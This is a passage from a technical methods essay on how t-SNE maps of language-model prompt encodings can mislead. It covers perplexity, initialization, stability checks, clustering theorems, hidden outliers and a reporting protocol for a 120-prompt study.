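Having 9% of the affinity between categories doesn't necessarily merge them, since the other 91% still holds each one together. The 9% can even be useful, because the algorithm arranges the categories relative to each other using only these links, and without them the clusters may land anywhere. But as perplexity approaches the number of prompts, n, the affinities become equal and carry no information about neighbours. Li and Mossel prove that once perplexity reaches n − 1, the best possible map puts every point in the same place.

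Perplexity can also be too low to keep a category together. In an eight-class dataset from *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, by van der Hoorn and colleagues, a perplexity of 30 split single classes into several islands. Using their method, they estimated that the whole dataset needed a perplexity of 606, and that one class needed 1,331 to stay together. A researcher who saw only the default map might have reported the islands as subcategories.

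The usual advice on perplexity is meant for datasets of certain sizes. Van der Maaten and Hinton wrote that typical values are between 5 and 50 and that results are fairly robust to the choice, but their maps showed 400 to 6,000 images. Later researchers, mostly working with large collections of cells, have suggested values as high as 1% of the sample size, but for 120 prompts that would be 1.2, which is too low to be useful. OpenTSNE's guide notes that with 100 points, a perplexity of 30 already covers a third of the data. For a study of prompts, it makes more sense to compare perplexity with the number of prompts in each category, template and family of paraphrases.

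### Experiments with known answers

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Distill, 2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson ran t-SNE on artificial data whose structure they knew.

One dataset was pure noise: 500 points drawn from a single bell-shaped cloud in 100 dimensions. At perplexity 2 the map showed dramatic clusters. At perplexity 30 the points were spread almost evenly, which is a fair picture of such a cloud. The clusters appear because every point has a nearest neighbour, even in noise. When each point has only about two effective neighbours, attraction pulls small sets of points together and repulsion pushes the sets apart. The comparison of GPT-2 models that found partial separation between tasks used a perplexity of 3, so its clusters would need checking at higher values.

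Low perplexity can also mislead when the prompts include several versions of each problem. If each problem appears in three templates, a prompt's two nearest neighbours are often the other two versions of the same problem, so a map at perplexity 2 may break into islands of three. Each island will be a single colour because its members share a category, but the map won't show whether different algebra problems are close to each other.

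Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE on two clouds of points, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the clouds looked about the same size on the maps. This happens because t-SNE sets a separate width for each point, and the widths are small in the dense cloud and large in the sparse one. So if geometry prompts form a larger patch than algebra prompts, a researcher can't infer that the model represents geometry with more variety.

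To test whether t-SNE preserves the spacing between clusters, they placed three clusters of 50 points so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. At low perplexities the clusters looked equally spaced. A perplexity of 50 reproduced the spacing well. At 100 the spacing was also right, but one cluster looked much too small. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried, up to 100, gave a good result.

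smallvis' *three clusters*, a page of documentation for an R package, repeats the experiment and adds higher values. With 200 points per cloud, a perplexity of 200 restored the correct spacing. In both versions, then, the value that worked equalled the size of a cluster. This was an easy case with three equal clouds in two dimensions, and the documentation warns that its results may not generalise. With unequal categories, no single perplexity equals the size of every category. The researcher also needs to know the right answer to recognise which map is correct, and in a study of hidden states nobody does.

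### Choosing perplexity without using the categories

Researchers sometimes choose the perplexity that best groups points with the same label. In *J-PLUS* (2026), a search for unusual objects in a sky survey, astronomers tuned perplexity partly to favour grouping sources that an astronomical database classifies similarly. They also inspected the objects' spectra, so the grouping wasn't their only evidence. The same tuning would be circular in a study that offers the map as evidence for categories.

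Van der Maaten and Hinton argue that picking the best of several maps is much less of a problem than picking the model that does best on test data, because a map is meant to show structure in the data at hand, not to generalise. That is reasonable for exploration, but it doesn't justify picking the map with the most cleanly separated colours and then concluding that a model separates categories, since that conclusion is meant to hold for prompts outside the study.

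The final loss is a fair way to choose between runs at the same perplexity, because computing it doesn't involve the labels. It can't be used to choose between perplexities, because each perplexity has its own table of affinities and the loss tends to fall as perplexity rises, even if the map gets no better.

Lin and Fukuyama (2023), in *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise*, offer a more principled way to choose perplexity. They scored maps by trustworthiness, which falls when close neighbours on the map were not close neighbours in the data. They calculated this score once against the noisy data and once against the underlying signal without the noise. In one test, the signal was two interlocked rings of 250 points each. The best perplexity was 40 when maps were scored against the noisy data and 80 when they were scored against the signal, and only the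 map at 80 separated the rings.

Another test, which resembles a study of categories, used seven clusters of 50 points in 60 dimensions, 53 of which contained only noise. The best perplexity was 55 when maps were compared with the noisy data and 60 when they were compared with the signal, both slightly more than the size of a cluster. The average silhouette score was 0.121 for the first map and 0.178 for the second, so the choice mattered, but neither map separated the clusters cleanly.

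Lin and Fukuyama conclude that the usual perplexity values are too small and make t-SNE fit the noise. This is convincing for their simulated data, where they knew the signal, but for real data they had to estimate it. With 864 cells, for example, they took the first five principal components as the signal, and the best perplexity rose from 40 to 120. If the difference between categories lies in later components, this method treats it as noise and may choose a perplexity that hides it.

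### Starting positions and random seeds

The loss has many local minima, which are arrangements that no small movement of the points can improve. Which one the algorithm reaches depends on where the points start. The original method places them at random very close to the origin. A number called the random seed determines these placements, so runs with different seeds can put the same clusters in different places or split a group that another run keeps together.

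Wattenberg and colleagues found that how much a t-SNE map changes between runs depends on the data and the perplexity. They ran t-SNE five times on points along a knotted loop. At perplexity 2, two runs produced a circle and the other three broke the loop in different ways. At perplexity 50, all five maps were the same apart from rotation or reflection.

A common alternative is to start from the first two principal components, which roughly preserve the largest distances. *Statistical embedding* (2021) summarises experiments in which Kobak and Linderman compared t-SNE with UMAP, a related algorithm that uses an informative starting arrangement by default. Both algorithms preserved large-scale structure poorly from random starts but did equally well when given informative ones, so UMAP's apparent advantage had come from its starting positions. De Bodt and colleagues likewise say that modern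 software benefits from informative starts.

Scikit-learn changed its default t-SNE starting positions from random to principal components in version 1.2, so two papers that both report default settings may have used different ones. Under the newer default, repeating t-SNE with different seeds is a meaningless stability check, because every run starts from the same principal components and produces almost the same map. To test whether the result depends on the starting positions, the researcher has to use random starts.

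Initializing t-SNE with principal components is still the better choice for the main figure, but any large-scale arrangement in that figure may be left over from the initialization. If algebra appears beside number theory, a plot of the principal components will show more directly whether the encodings support that placement.

### When a run has finished

A map can look structured because the algorithm was stopped too early. When Wattenberg and colleagues stopped runs on two simple clusters after 10, 20, 60 and 120 steps, the maps showed the clusters squeezed into lines or even points. Their finished maps took 5,000 steps at a low learning rate, which controls how far points move at each step, but no fixed number of steps is enough for every dataset.

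By default, scikit-learn runs t-SNE for at most 1,000 steps. It stops sooner if the loss has not improved for 300 steps or the gradient is almost zero. The researcher can double the maximum to check whether the map or the final loss changes, which takes seconds with only 120 prompts. The dataset is also small enough to use the exact method instead of the default, which approximates the repulsive forces to save time on large datasets.

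Learning rates are not always directly comparable across software packages. At the usual exaggeration of 12, scikit-learn automatically sets the rate to n/48 or 50, whichever is larger, so a study with 120 prompts gets 50. Many other packages define the rate differently, and 50 in scikit-learn corresponds to 200 in those. De Bodt and colleagues advise most users to leave such technical settings at their defaults, but consider perplexity worth varying because different values reveal different aspects of the data.

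### Reducing dimensions first

Researchers often use principal component analysis to reduce the number of dimensions in the encodings before running t-SNE. Van der Maaten and Hinton kept 30 components, and scikit-learn's documentation suggests about 50 when the number of dimensions is very high. This speeds up the distance calculations and removes some noise.

Speed is rarely a reason to reduce prompt encodings to 30 or 50 principal components before running t-SNE. Any 120 encodings lie within a space of at most 119 dimensions, even if each one has 4,096 coordinates. Keeping all 119 components therefore preserves every Euclidean distance exactly and still leaves t-SNE far fewer numbers to process. Keeping only 30 or 50 changes the distances, and so can change the map.

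Discarding components that contain only differences between individual prompts makes the categories look further apart. But if the categories differ only in low-variance directions, as languages did in Holmström and colleagues' study, keeping only the largest components removes the difference the researcher was looking for. De Bodt and colleagues warn that discarding components can affect the results, especially when it removes much of the variance. It is safest to compare the map with one made from all the components, and to report how much variance the reduced version keeps.

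Cosine distances need a different approach, because dropping components changes the angles between encodings. The researcher can scale each encoding to length 1 (after centring, if the analysis uses it) and run t-SNE with Euclidean distance. Squared distances are then twice the cosine distances, and the factor of two doesn't affect the affinities. This also allows a principal-component start, which scikit-learn doesn't allow when the user supplies a distance matrix.

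### Stable maps of noise

Repeating t-SNE with new random seeds shows whether the result depends on the particular optimization run, but not whether the structure is real, because every run uses the same encodings, including the points that are neighbours only by chance.

*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) illustrates both problems with 31 datasets. For each dataset, the researchers ran UMAP up to 1,000 times at its default settings, rotated and scaled the maps to fit a reference map as closely as possible, and measured the remaining differences. Stability varied greatly between datasets. With a set of three-dimensional circles, the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run. With points from a single bell-shaped cloud in three dimensions, the maps were extremely stable, and the median of 1,000 runs was almost identical to a single run, but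 they all showed dense and sparse areas that were accidents of the sample.

These experiments used UMAP, so the numbers may not hold for t-SNE, particularly with random starts. The cause of the false stability applies to both algorithms, since both work from a fixed set of neighbours. The study proposes changing the data slightly before each run, by adding noise or leaving out some points, and then combining the maps. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false structure without much effect on standard measures of map quality. Larger changes made the maps less faithful to close neighbours but generally improved some measures of the larger structure.

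Leaving out some prompts is usually the more useful check, because it shows whether the map depends on a few problems. *Topeax* (2026), which presents a method for finding topics in text, varies perplexity (2, 5, 30, 50 and 100) and sample size (from 250 documents to the whole collection) to test whether the topics are stable. The researcher should leave out whole problems, with all their paraphrases, and lower the perplexity in proportion. Otherwise, the perplexity will be larger relative to the size of the categories, and the map may change for that reason alone.

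### A protocol for 120 prompts

The following steps use the crossed design with four categories, ten problems per category and three templates. Each category has 30 prompts, so each prompt shares its category with 29 others and its family with two others.

1. Fix the layer, the pooling rule, the distance and any centring before making a map. Keep all the principal components, or decide on a smaller number now.

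2. Make one map at each of the perplexities 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50, starting from principal components and leaving the technical settings at their defaults. The first three values are below the size of a category and the last two are above the 29 available neighbours. Double the number of steps once at each value to check that the runs have finished.

3. At each perplexity, make ten more maps from random starts with different seeds. Ignore rotations and reflections. If groups split or merge between runs, compare the final losses and report the disagreement, even if the lowest loss belongs to a tidy map.

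4. Draw ten subsamples, each with eight of the ten problems from every category and all three versions of each problem. This leaves 96 prompts, 24 per category. Multiply the perplexities by 0.8, to 4, 8, 16, 24 and 40, and check whether the same groups appear.

5. Run the same perplexities on matched noise. If m is the average of the n encodings x<sub>k</sub>, each noise vector is m + Σ<sub>k</sub> g<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>k</sub> − m)/√(n − 1), with a fresh set of random numbers g<sub>k</sub> from a standard normal distribution. Over many draws, these vectors have the same average and the same variance in every direction as the encodings, but they form one smooth cloud. Any islands in their maps come from chance and from the algorithm.

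6. Compare real and noise maps in grey, before adding colours. One way is to mix a real map with 19 noise maps and ask someone who has seen none of them to pick the odd one out, which would succeed by luck one time in twenty. Families of paraphrases would give the real map away, so this comparison needs one version of each problem. That leaves 40 prompts, for which perplexities between 5 and 15 are reasonable.

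7. Colour the maps by category, template, length and source, and publish the maps from the whole grid, at least in an appendix. De Bodt and colleagues recommend equal scales on both axes and no tick marks, since tick marks suggest that readers can measure distances between clusters.

The methods section should report the software and its version, the number of prompts in each category, the distance and preprocessing, and the number of components and the variance they keep. It should also include the perplexity, starting positions, seeds, learning rate, exaggeration, number of steps and final loss. If the researchers tried other perplexities, layers or subsets before choosing the published map, they should list them and describe how the maps differed. De Bodt and colleagues also suggest reporting a quality measure when a map is important to the argument, such as the fraction of each point's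 nearest neighbours that the map preserves.

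## What a t-SNE map implies about the encodings

If encodings form compact, widely separated groups, t-SNE will usually show them, and mathematicians have proved this for some idealised cases. But a researcher reading a map has to infer groups in the encodings from groups on the map. That inference is much less secure, because encodings whose categories differ only slightly can produce exactly the same map as encodings whose categories are far apart.

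### When clusters must appear on the map

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, analysed early exaggeration, the opening phase in which t-SNE multiplies every affinity by a constant. Let α be that constant, h the step size and |C| the number of points in a cluster. They made three assumptions:

- Any two points in the same cluster have an affinity p<sub>ij</sub> of at least 1/(10n|C|).
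- For each point, αh times the sum of its affinities within its own cluster is between 1/100 and 9/10.
- Every point starts within 0.01 of the origin on both axes of the map.

If each point divided its weight evenly within its cluster, every pair in the cluster would have an affinity of about 1/(n|C|). The assumption about affinities therefore requires even the most distant pair in a cluster to have at least a tenth of that amount. The assumption about αh keeps the steps long enough to make progress but short enough not to overshoot.

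Under these assumptions, the cluster's diameter on the map shrinks exponentially until it is at most

c h (α Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>ij</sub> + 1/n)

where c is a constant and the sum runs over the points in other clusters. If that sum is tiny, the cluster contracts to a small ball.

Two clusters could still contract to the same place. Linderman and Steinerberger considered this extremely unlikely with a random start. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that clusters stay apart if they are spherical and well separated, which they defined with a number γ for the whole dataset and a number b for each cluster:

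- Two points in the same cluster have a squared distance of at least b/(1 + γ).
- Each point has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of b.
- Two points in different clusters have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two clusters' b values.

If most distances within a cluster are nearly equal and all distances between clusters are clearly larger, then with suitable settings, early exaggeration has at least a 99% chance of placing every point at least twice as far from every point outside its cluster as from any point inside it.

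The conditions are demanding. In the earlier crossed design where category dominates, squared distances are 6, 8 or 12 within a category and 24 or 28 between categories. More than half of each category lies within a squared distance of 12 but not within 8, so b is 12. The smallest squared distance, 6, then requires γ to be at least 1. With 120 prompts, squared distances between categories would have to be at least 12 × (1 + log 120), or about 69. Although the categories are easy to see in the distances, they fail the test, partly because paraphrases of one problem are so close together.

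Neither theorem covers a typical run on 120 prompts. Linderman and Steinerberger limit a product to 9/10, but with the common settings α = 12 and h = 200 that product is about 2,400/n, or 20 for 120 prompts. Arora and colleagues require an exaggeration factor far above k²√n log n and far below n, where k is the number of clusters. For four categories and 120 prompts, the lower limit is about 840 and the upper limit is 120, so no factor qualifies. The theorems explain why t-SNE tends to find clusters in large datasets, but they don't guarantee that it will in a small one.

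t-SNE can separate clouds whose centroids are close together relative to their spread. For bell-shaped clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the proof by Arora and colleagues requires the centroids to be only about d<sup>1/4</sup> apart in d dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 4,096 dimensions that is 8 units, whereas the points lie about 64 units from their own centroid. They also proved that t-SNE can partly separate two clouds with the same centre if one is between 1.5 and 10 times as spread out as the other. The tighter cloud appears as a cluster, so a visible cluster does not prove that a category has its own centre.

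### Clusters that go missing

Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked these conditions on nine datasets with known groups. At a perplexity of 30, the share of same-cluster pairs below Linderman and Steinerberger's minimum affinity ranged from 10% for a set of object images to 95% for two interlocking spirals. It was 46% for 10,000 handwritten digits, the kind of data Linderman and Steinerberger used as their real-life example. Arora and colleagues' separation condition failed in all nine datasets for every γ Yang and colleagues tried, from 10<sup>−10</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup>. Even at the most favourable γ, over half the pairs violated it.

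t-SNE can still give good maps of some of the nine datasets despite these failures, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. It maps the handwritten digits well, for example. But Yang and colleagues found five datasets where the table of affinities, sorted by cluster, had clear blocks along the diagonal and the map had no corresponding clusters.

| Data | Points | Dimensions | t-SNE map |
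|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle readings (SHUTTLE) | 58,000 | 9 | A diamond made of many small groups |
| Engine data from a neural network competition (IJCNN) | 126,701 | 22 | A diamond made of many small groups |
| Radar profiles of forests (TOMORADAR) | 120,024 | 8,192 | A diamond made of many small groups |
| Measurements of single cells | 1,000,000 | 17 | Nearly a single ball |
| Simulated particle collisions (HIGGS) | 11,000,000 | 28 | A tangle with no clear groups |

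For the three smallest datasets, Yang and colleagues varied the perplexity from 10 to 150 and changed the curve t-SNE uses to convert map distances into similarities, but the main clusters still didn't appear. Better optimisation algorithms often reached a lower loss without showing the clusters. Another method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, did show them, but its maps had a worse (higher) t-SNE loss than the maps that hid them. Poor optimisation alone therefore doesn't explain why t-SNE missed the clusters.

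This is a good reason not to treat the map with the lowest loss as the most faithful picture of clusters. The failures may be less common in small studies. The radar data have three classes averaging 40,000 points, so even a perplexity of 150 covers a tiny fraction of a class, and little in t-SNE keeps the class in one piece. With 30 prompts per category, a researcher can easily choose a perplexity close to the size of a category. Even in small studies, though, a map without groups is weak evidence that the encodings have none.

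### Why the map hides how strong the clustering is

Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE map can't show how strongly its input is clustered. Their proof relies on the fact that adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the affinities unchanged.

Let D<sub>ij</sub> be the squared distance between encodings i and j, and add C to every D<sub>ij</sub> with i ≠ j. The new affinity is

exp(−(D<sub>ij</sub> + C)/2σ<sub>i</sub>²) / Σ<sub>k≠i</sub> exp(−(D<sub>ik</sub> + C)/2σ<sub>i</sub>²)

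The numerator and every term in the denominator are multiplied by exp(−C/2σ<sub>i</sub>²), which cancels and leaves the old affinity. This holds for any width σ<sub>i</sub>, so each width gives the same perplexity as before, and the algorithm chooses the same widths. All the affinities are therefore identical for both datasets. Since the loss depends on the encodings only through the affinities, every map has the same loss for both datasets.

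We can always construct points with these new distances by giving each encoding its own extra dimension, in which it has the value √(C/2) and all the others have 0. Any two encodings then differ by √(C/2) in two of the extra dimensions, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance.

For example, suppose that two categories have squared distances of 1 within them and 4 between them. The distances are then 1 and 2, so every encoding has a silhouette score of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding 100 to each squared distance makes the distances about 10.05 and 10.20, and the silhouette score falls to about 0.015. By this measure, the categories have almost disappeared, but both datasets have the same set of t-SNE solutions at every perplexity because t-SNE depends only on the difference between the squared distances, which is 3 in both cases.

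The general theorem applies to any dataset and any division into groups of at least two points. If the silhouette score is S, then for any ε between 0 and 1 there is another dataset with a score of εS and the same t-SNE solutions. Bergam and colleagues call the second dataset an impostor. They also proved that a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from encodings with any score between 0 and 1. Similar results hold for two other common measures of clustering, the Calinski–Harabasz and Dunn indices.

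They tested this on the genetic measurements of 2,638 cells used in the earlier comparison of distance matrices. To build the impostor, they shrank all the squared distances until the largest was a small number ε, added 1 to each, and used classical multidimensional scaling to find points with those distances. A tree made by merging the closest cells had the same branches in both datasets, but in the impostor the merges happened at almost equal distances.

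Reducing the dimensions first with principal component analysis, a standard preprocessing step, breaks the exact equality because it discards part of the added distance, but it doesn't solve the problem. In tests with 1,000 points from two clouds in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still obtained similar maps from inputs with very different silhouette scores.

### The case for ignoring the constant

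Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that this property can be useful. Random noise in many independent dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, so t-SNE largely removes it. When they sampled two clouds of points in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became steadily more equal as the number of dimensions increased, but the maps hardly changed.

Suppose two categories have 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a category, and their centroids are 30 units apart. Squared distances average 8,192 within a category and 9,092 between categories, so the silhouette score is only about 0.05. Yet the centroids are 30 standard deviations apart along the line between them, and a threshold halfway along that line would separate the categories almost perfectly. The two clear islands on a t-SNE map would reflect this separation better than the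 silhouette score does.

The noise doesn't cancel completely, because squared distances within a category vary, with a standard deviation of about 181. In the earlier example, the 10-unit gap between centroids adds only 100 to the squared distance between points in different categories, so a map might mix the categories even though a simple cut separates them.

An impostor also keeps its clusters. The added dimensions leave the original ones unchanged, so a probe that used only the originals would work as well as before. Adding the constant also preserves the order of the distances, so every encoding keeps the same nearest neighbours. But the categories account for a smaller share of the variation. Ignoring the constant is often an advantage when a researcher wants to know whether categories can be told apart, but it makes the map misleading as evidence that a model organises its encodings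 mainly by category, because the individual differences that t-SNE ignores may be a hundred times larger than the differences between categories.

### Nearly equal distances

The same property makes t-SNE unstable when all distances are similar. Bergam and colleagues proved that any two maps t-SNE can produce for n points can come from two datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. They demonstrated this by starting with 200 equidistant points and changing the squared distances by at most 1%, which produced very different maps.

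They designed these changes to produce particular maps, and random errors of 1% would be unlikely to produce the same ones. The result still matters for encodings, because distances in thousands of dimensions can vary by only a few per cent. Small systematic differences, such as those from prompt length or a shared prefix, can then determine the layout of the whole map. Switching to UMAP doesn't solve the problem. Adding a constant can change a UMAP map, but in their tests UMAP's maps of the cells and the impostor looked much alike, and UMAP was as unstable as t-SNE when distances were nearly equal.

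### Outliers that look ordinary

A t-SNE map also hides how unusual an outlier is. Bergam and colleagues measured how far a point stands apart by taking the width of the largest empty strip between it and all the others, then dividing by the diameter of the others (or by 1 if that diameter is less than 1). This ratio can be any size in the encodings, but on a finished t-SNE map with many points it can't exceed about 3.27, whatever the input. In practice, they rarely saw it exceed 0.2 on a map.

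The limit exists because an outlier's affinities add up to at least 1/(2n) however far it is from the other encodings, and these affinities pull it towards the rest of the map. If it were far from the other points on the map, its map weights would be close to zero and the repulsion would be too weak to balance the pull.

A t-SNE map can hide outliers. In a sample of 5,050 users in financial data, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the other users, while principal component analysis separated most of the frauds from the rest. Bergam and colleagues added 1,100 distant outliers to encodings of 2,225 BBC news articles, and the five topic clusters on the map stayed intact. In a study of prompts, an outlier such as a truncated problem or one in the wrong language could appear at the edge of the algebra cluster, like an ordinary algebra prompt. A distance matrix would show it as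 a stripe of large distances.

### Jumps and fractures

Points between two categories can also end up in misleading places. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, studied this by adding one new point to a finished map. They kept the existing positions fixed and found the position that minimised the loss for the new point. Repeating this for many possible inputs shows where t-SNE would put each one.

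This leave-one-out method assumes that adding one point hardly moves the others. To check this, Liu and colleagues ran t-SNE with and without the extra point and compared the maps. The average change was 4–7% of the map's overall size with 1,000 points and 3–4% with 5,000. They didn't report results for a dataset as small as 120 prompts, where a single point has more influence.

In one experiment, t-SNE mapped 500 points from two overlapping clouds. As a new point moved in a straight line from one cloud's centre to the other's, its best position on the map jumped across a gap between the two clusters when it was 47–48% of the way, although the data had no gap there.

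Their analysis explains the jump. Put the centres of two distant map clusters at θ and −θ, and let y be the position of a new point near the middle. Split y into a part y<sub>∥</sub> along the line between the clusters and a part y<sub>⊥</sub> at right angles to it. If the point has slightly more affinity for the cluster at θ, by an amount proportional to ε, the force on it is approximately

(y<sub>∥</sub> − y<sub>⊥</sub> + εθ) / |θ|²

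The −y<sub>⊥</sub> term pulls the point onto the line, and the y<sub>∥</sub> term pushes it away from the middle, so even a tiny bias ε toward one cluster decides which way it moves. A problem that is half algebra and half geometry would therefore tend to land at the edge of one cluster instead of between the two. Liu and colleagues call this an overconfidence-inducing discontinuity because it makes cluster membership look more certain than it is.

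The other type of jump, called fracture-inducing, occurs when perplexity is too low. The loss for a new point then has many small, irregularly placed local minima. Points get stuck in them and form small groups that aren't in the data.

Liu and colleagues propose a score for each problem, and neither score uses category labels. The perturbation score detects points near a jump. It moves encoding x<sub>i</sub> a distance λ along each of the first three principal components, in both directions, and records the largest resulting move on the map:

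max<sub>e</sub> |f<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> + λe) − y<sub>i</sub>|

Here f<sub>i</sub> gives the best map position for the changed encoding while all other points stay fixed. A high score means that a modest change to the encoding would move the point to a different part of the map.

The singularity score detects fractures. A point's score is 1/λ<sub>min</sub>, where λ<sub>min</sub> is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the point's map position. This eigenvalue measures how steeply the loss rises in the flattest direction. If the loss is almost flat in that direction, the score is high, and a tiny change in the encoding can move the point a long way on the map.

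Liu and colleagues tested the perturbation score on the internal vectors that an image classifier produced for 2,000 photographs from ten categories and 1,000 images of textures. On the t-SNE map, some textures sat inside the clusters for deer, trucks and cars. The score distinguished these textures from the photographs with an average accuracy of 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two standard methods for finding unusual data scored 0.70 and 0.41. The perturbation score is therefore useful for choosing which points to inspect, though it would miss many misplaced ones.

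The singularity score can help choose a perplexity without looking at the categories. Liu and colleagues average the highest 5% of scores at each perplexity and look for the point where this average stops falling quickly. For 421 mouse stem cells, this gave a perplexity of 25. Distances to neighbours on that map had a median correlation of 0.56 with the original distances, compared with 0.50 at a perplexity of 3, which one rival method recommended. In a study of 120 prompts, the highest 5% is only six scores, so the average may be too noisy to show clearly where it stops falling quickly.

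Low scores don't prove that a map is correct. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the starting positions and the optimisation can cause distortions that their scores miss. The scores also can't rule out a confound, since a map may reliably place every prompt by its length.

### Gaps, sizes and positions

Bergam and colleagues' proof includes an exactly solvable case that shows why the gap between two clusters doesn't measure the distance between their encodings. If 60 prompts share one encoding and another 60 share a different one, the best map puts each group at a single point. The gap between the points is √(R − 1), where R is the affinity of a same-group pair divided by that of a mixed pair. R depends only on the perplexity and the group sizes.

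| Perplexity | Gap on the map |
|---|---|
| 60 | 21 |
| 80 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1.6 |

The gap on the map is the same whether the two encodings are 1 unit apart or 1,000. At a perplexity of 59 or less, t-SNE assigns no affinity between the groups, so the loss keeps falling as they move apart, and the gap depends on when the algorithm stops. Real encodings vary within each category, but the gaps between categories on the map also depend on the perplexity and the length of the run.

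The size of a cluster on the map is also a poor measure of how varied a category is, as Wattenberg and colleagues found with their two clouds. Linderman and Steinerberger's bound on a cluster's diameter after early exaggeration depends on two software settings, the exaggeration factor and the step size, and on the affinity that the cluster shares with others.

The relative positions of well-separated clusters may come from the random initialization. Arora and colleagues proved that clusters don't merge by showing that the cluster centres start at slightly different random places and then move too little to meet. Their theorem doesn't guarantee which clusters will be neighbours, so algebra may be next to number theory on such a map by chance.

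Some distortion is unavoidable with any method. On a plane, a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most six others, because any two of them must be at least 60 degrees apart as seen from that point, or one would be closer to the other than to it. In thousands of dimensions, one encoding near the centre can be the nearest neighbour of all the rest, and no flat map can reproduce that. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) proved more generally, in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations*, that any method limited to a fixed number of dimensions misrepresents the neighbourhoods in almost all datasets.

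### How researchers use these maps

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the use of interactive graphics to analyse data, in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. The reviewers identified seven tasks that researchers used such plots for, and used earlier benchmarks and user studies to judge which methods suited each.

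They found t-SNE and UMAP suitable for identifying neighbours, clusters and outliers, but unsuitable for comparing distances between points or clusters, comparing cluster densities, or judging how well labelled classes separate. They recommend principal component analysis or multidimensional scaling for those tasks. Most plots of categories in hidden states involve judging class separation, because the researcher colours the points by category and looks at how far apart the colours are.

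By this standard, t-SNE was the most frequently misused method, and UMAP had the highest rate of misuse. Researchers also used principal component analysis and multidimensional scaling for unsuitable tasks about half the time. Of all the papers, 44% gave no reason for their choice of method, and almost none reported settings such as perplexity. The pattern was similar in papers published after well-known guides to t-SNE and UMAP.

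Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who regularly use these methods. Five had trouble choosing a final map because the results changed so much with the settings, and three of those five didn't know how to choose the settings. Four knew of no methods besides t-SNE, UMAP and principal component analysis. Three said they used UMAP partly because reviewers might object to a less familiar method. Reviewers may therefore scrutinize these popular maps less than they would maps made with a less common method.

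The review counts a mismatch between method and task as misuse, without testing whether a paper's conclusion was wrong. It also covers visualisation research, so its rates may not apply to work on language models. Its judgement on outliers is hard to reconcile with Bergam and colleagues' results. That judgement relies largely on a study in which people found outliers more accurately with t-SNE and UMAP than with principal component analysis. Outliers slightly apart from a cluster may well be easier to see on a t-SNE map, while extreme ones lose most of their distance from the other points. It would therefore help to check the original distances as well when looking for faulty prompts.

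De Bodt and colleagues defend these maps as tools for exploration, and most of the evidence here is compatible with that. In the user study that Jeon and colleagues cite, people identified clusters best with t-SNE and UMAP. A false cluster does little harm if the researcher goes on to test it. Missed clusters are a harder problem for this view, because a researcher who doesn't see a cluster on the map has no reason to test for it. But Tara Chari and Lior Pachter argued in 2023, as Bergam and colleagues note, that the distortions in maps of single-cell data are severe enough to make t-SNE and UMAP unreliable even for exploration.

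## Testing the claim that categories share a common centre

A t-SNE map is not good evidence that categories share a centre, in any of the three senses that "sharing a centre" can have. The clusters on the map often surround an empty middle, which can look like a centre that all the categories share.

| Meaning | What it means numerically |
|---|---|
| Coinciding centroids | The categories have the same true average (claim 5) |
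| A large common mean | Every encoding contains the same large vector |
| Convergence | Encodings move closer to one point as they pass through the layers |

Encodings can have a large common mean, coinciding category centroids, or convergence across layers without having the other two. If every encoding includes the same component vector of length 100, and the algebra and geometry centroids are 10 units apart, the common mean is large but the centroids don't coincide. Two clouds centred on the origin have coinciding centroids but a common mean of zero. Convergence is a change between layers, so encodings from a single layer can't show it. Encodings may also converge on a different point for each category, which would leave the centroids apart.

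A large common mean is the easiest to check, using the mean-norm ratio. It is normal in language models, and a shared prefix can increase it, so it is not evidence about categories.

### Every set of points is close to its centroid

Researchers sometimes point out that encodings are closer to their centroid than to each other. This is true of any data. For n points with centroid c, the average over all pairs of distinct points satisfies

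mean |x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub>|² = 2n/(n − 1) × mean |x<sub>i</sub> − c|²

To prove it, write x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub> as (x<sub>i</sub> − c) − (x<sub>j</sub> − c). Its squared length is |x<sub>i</sub> − c|² + |x<sub>j</sub> − c|² − 2(x<sub>i</sub> − c) · (x<sub>j</sub> − c). The last term sums to zero over all i and j because deviations from a centroid add up to zero. That leaves 2n Σ|x<sub>i</sub> − c|², and dividing by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives the result.

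The four prompts used earlier to illustrate the silhouette score, at 0, 2, 5 and 9 on a line, have their centroid at 4. Their average squared distance to the centroid is 11.5, and their average squared distance to each other is 30.67, 8/3 times as large. As the number of points grows, this factor approaches 2. Points are then typically about 0.71 (1/√2) times as far from the centroid as from each other, whether they form one cloud, ten clusters or a ring with nothing in the middle.

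Cosine similarity behaves the same way. If 120 encodings of length 1 have an average similarity of 0.25 to each other, their average similarity to the centroid is 0.51.

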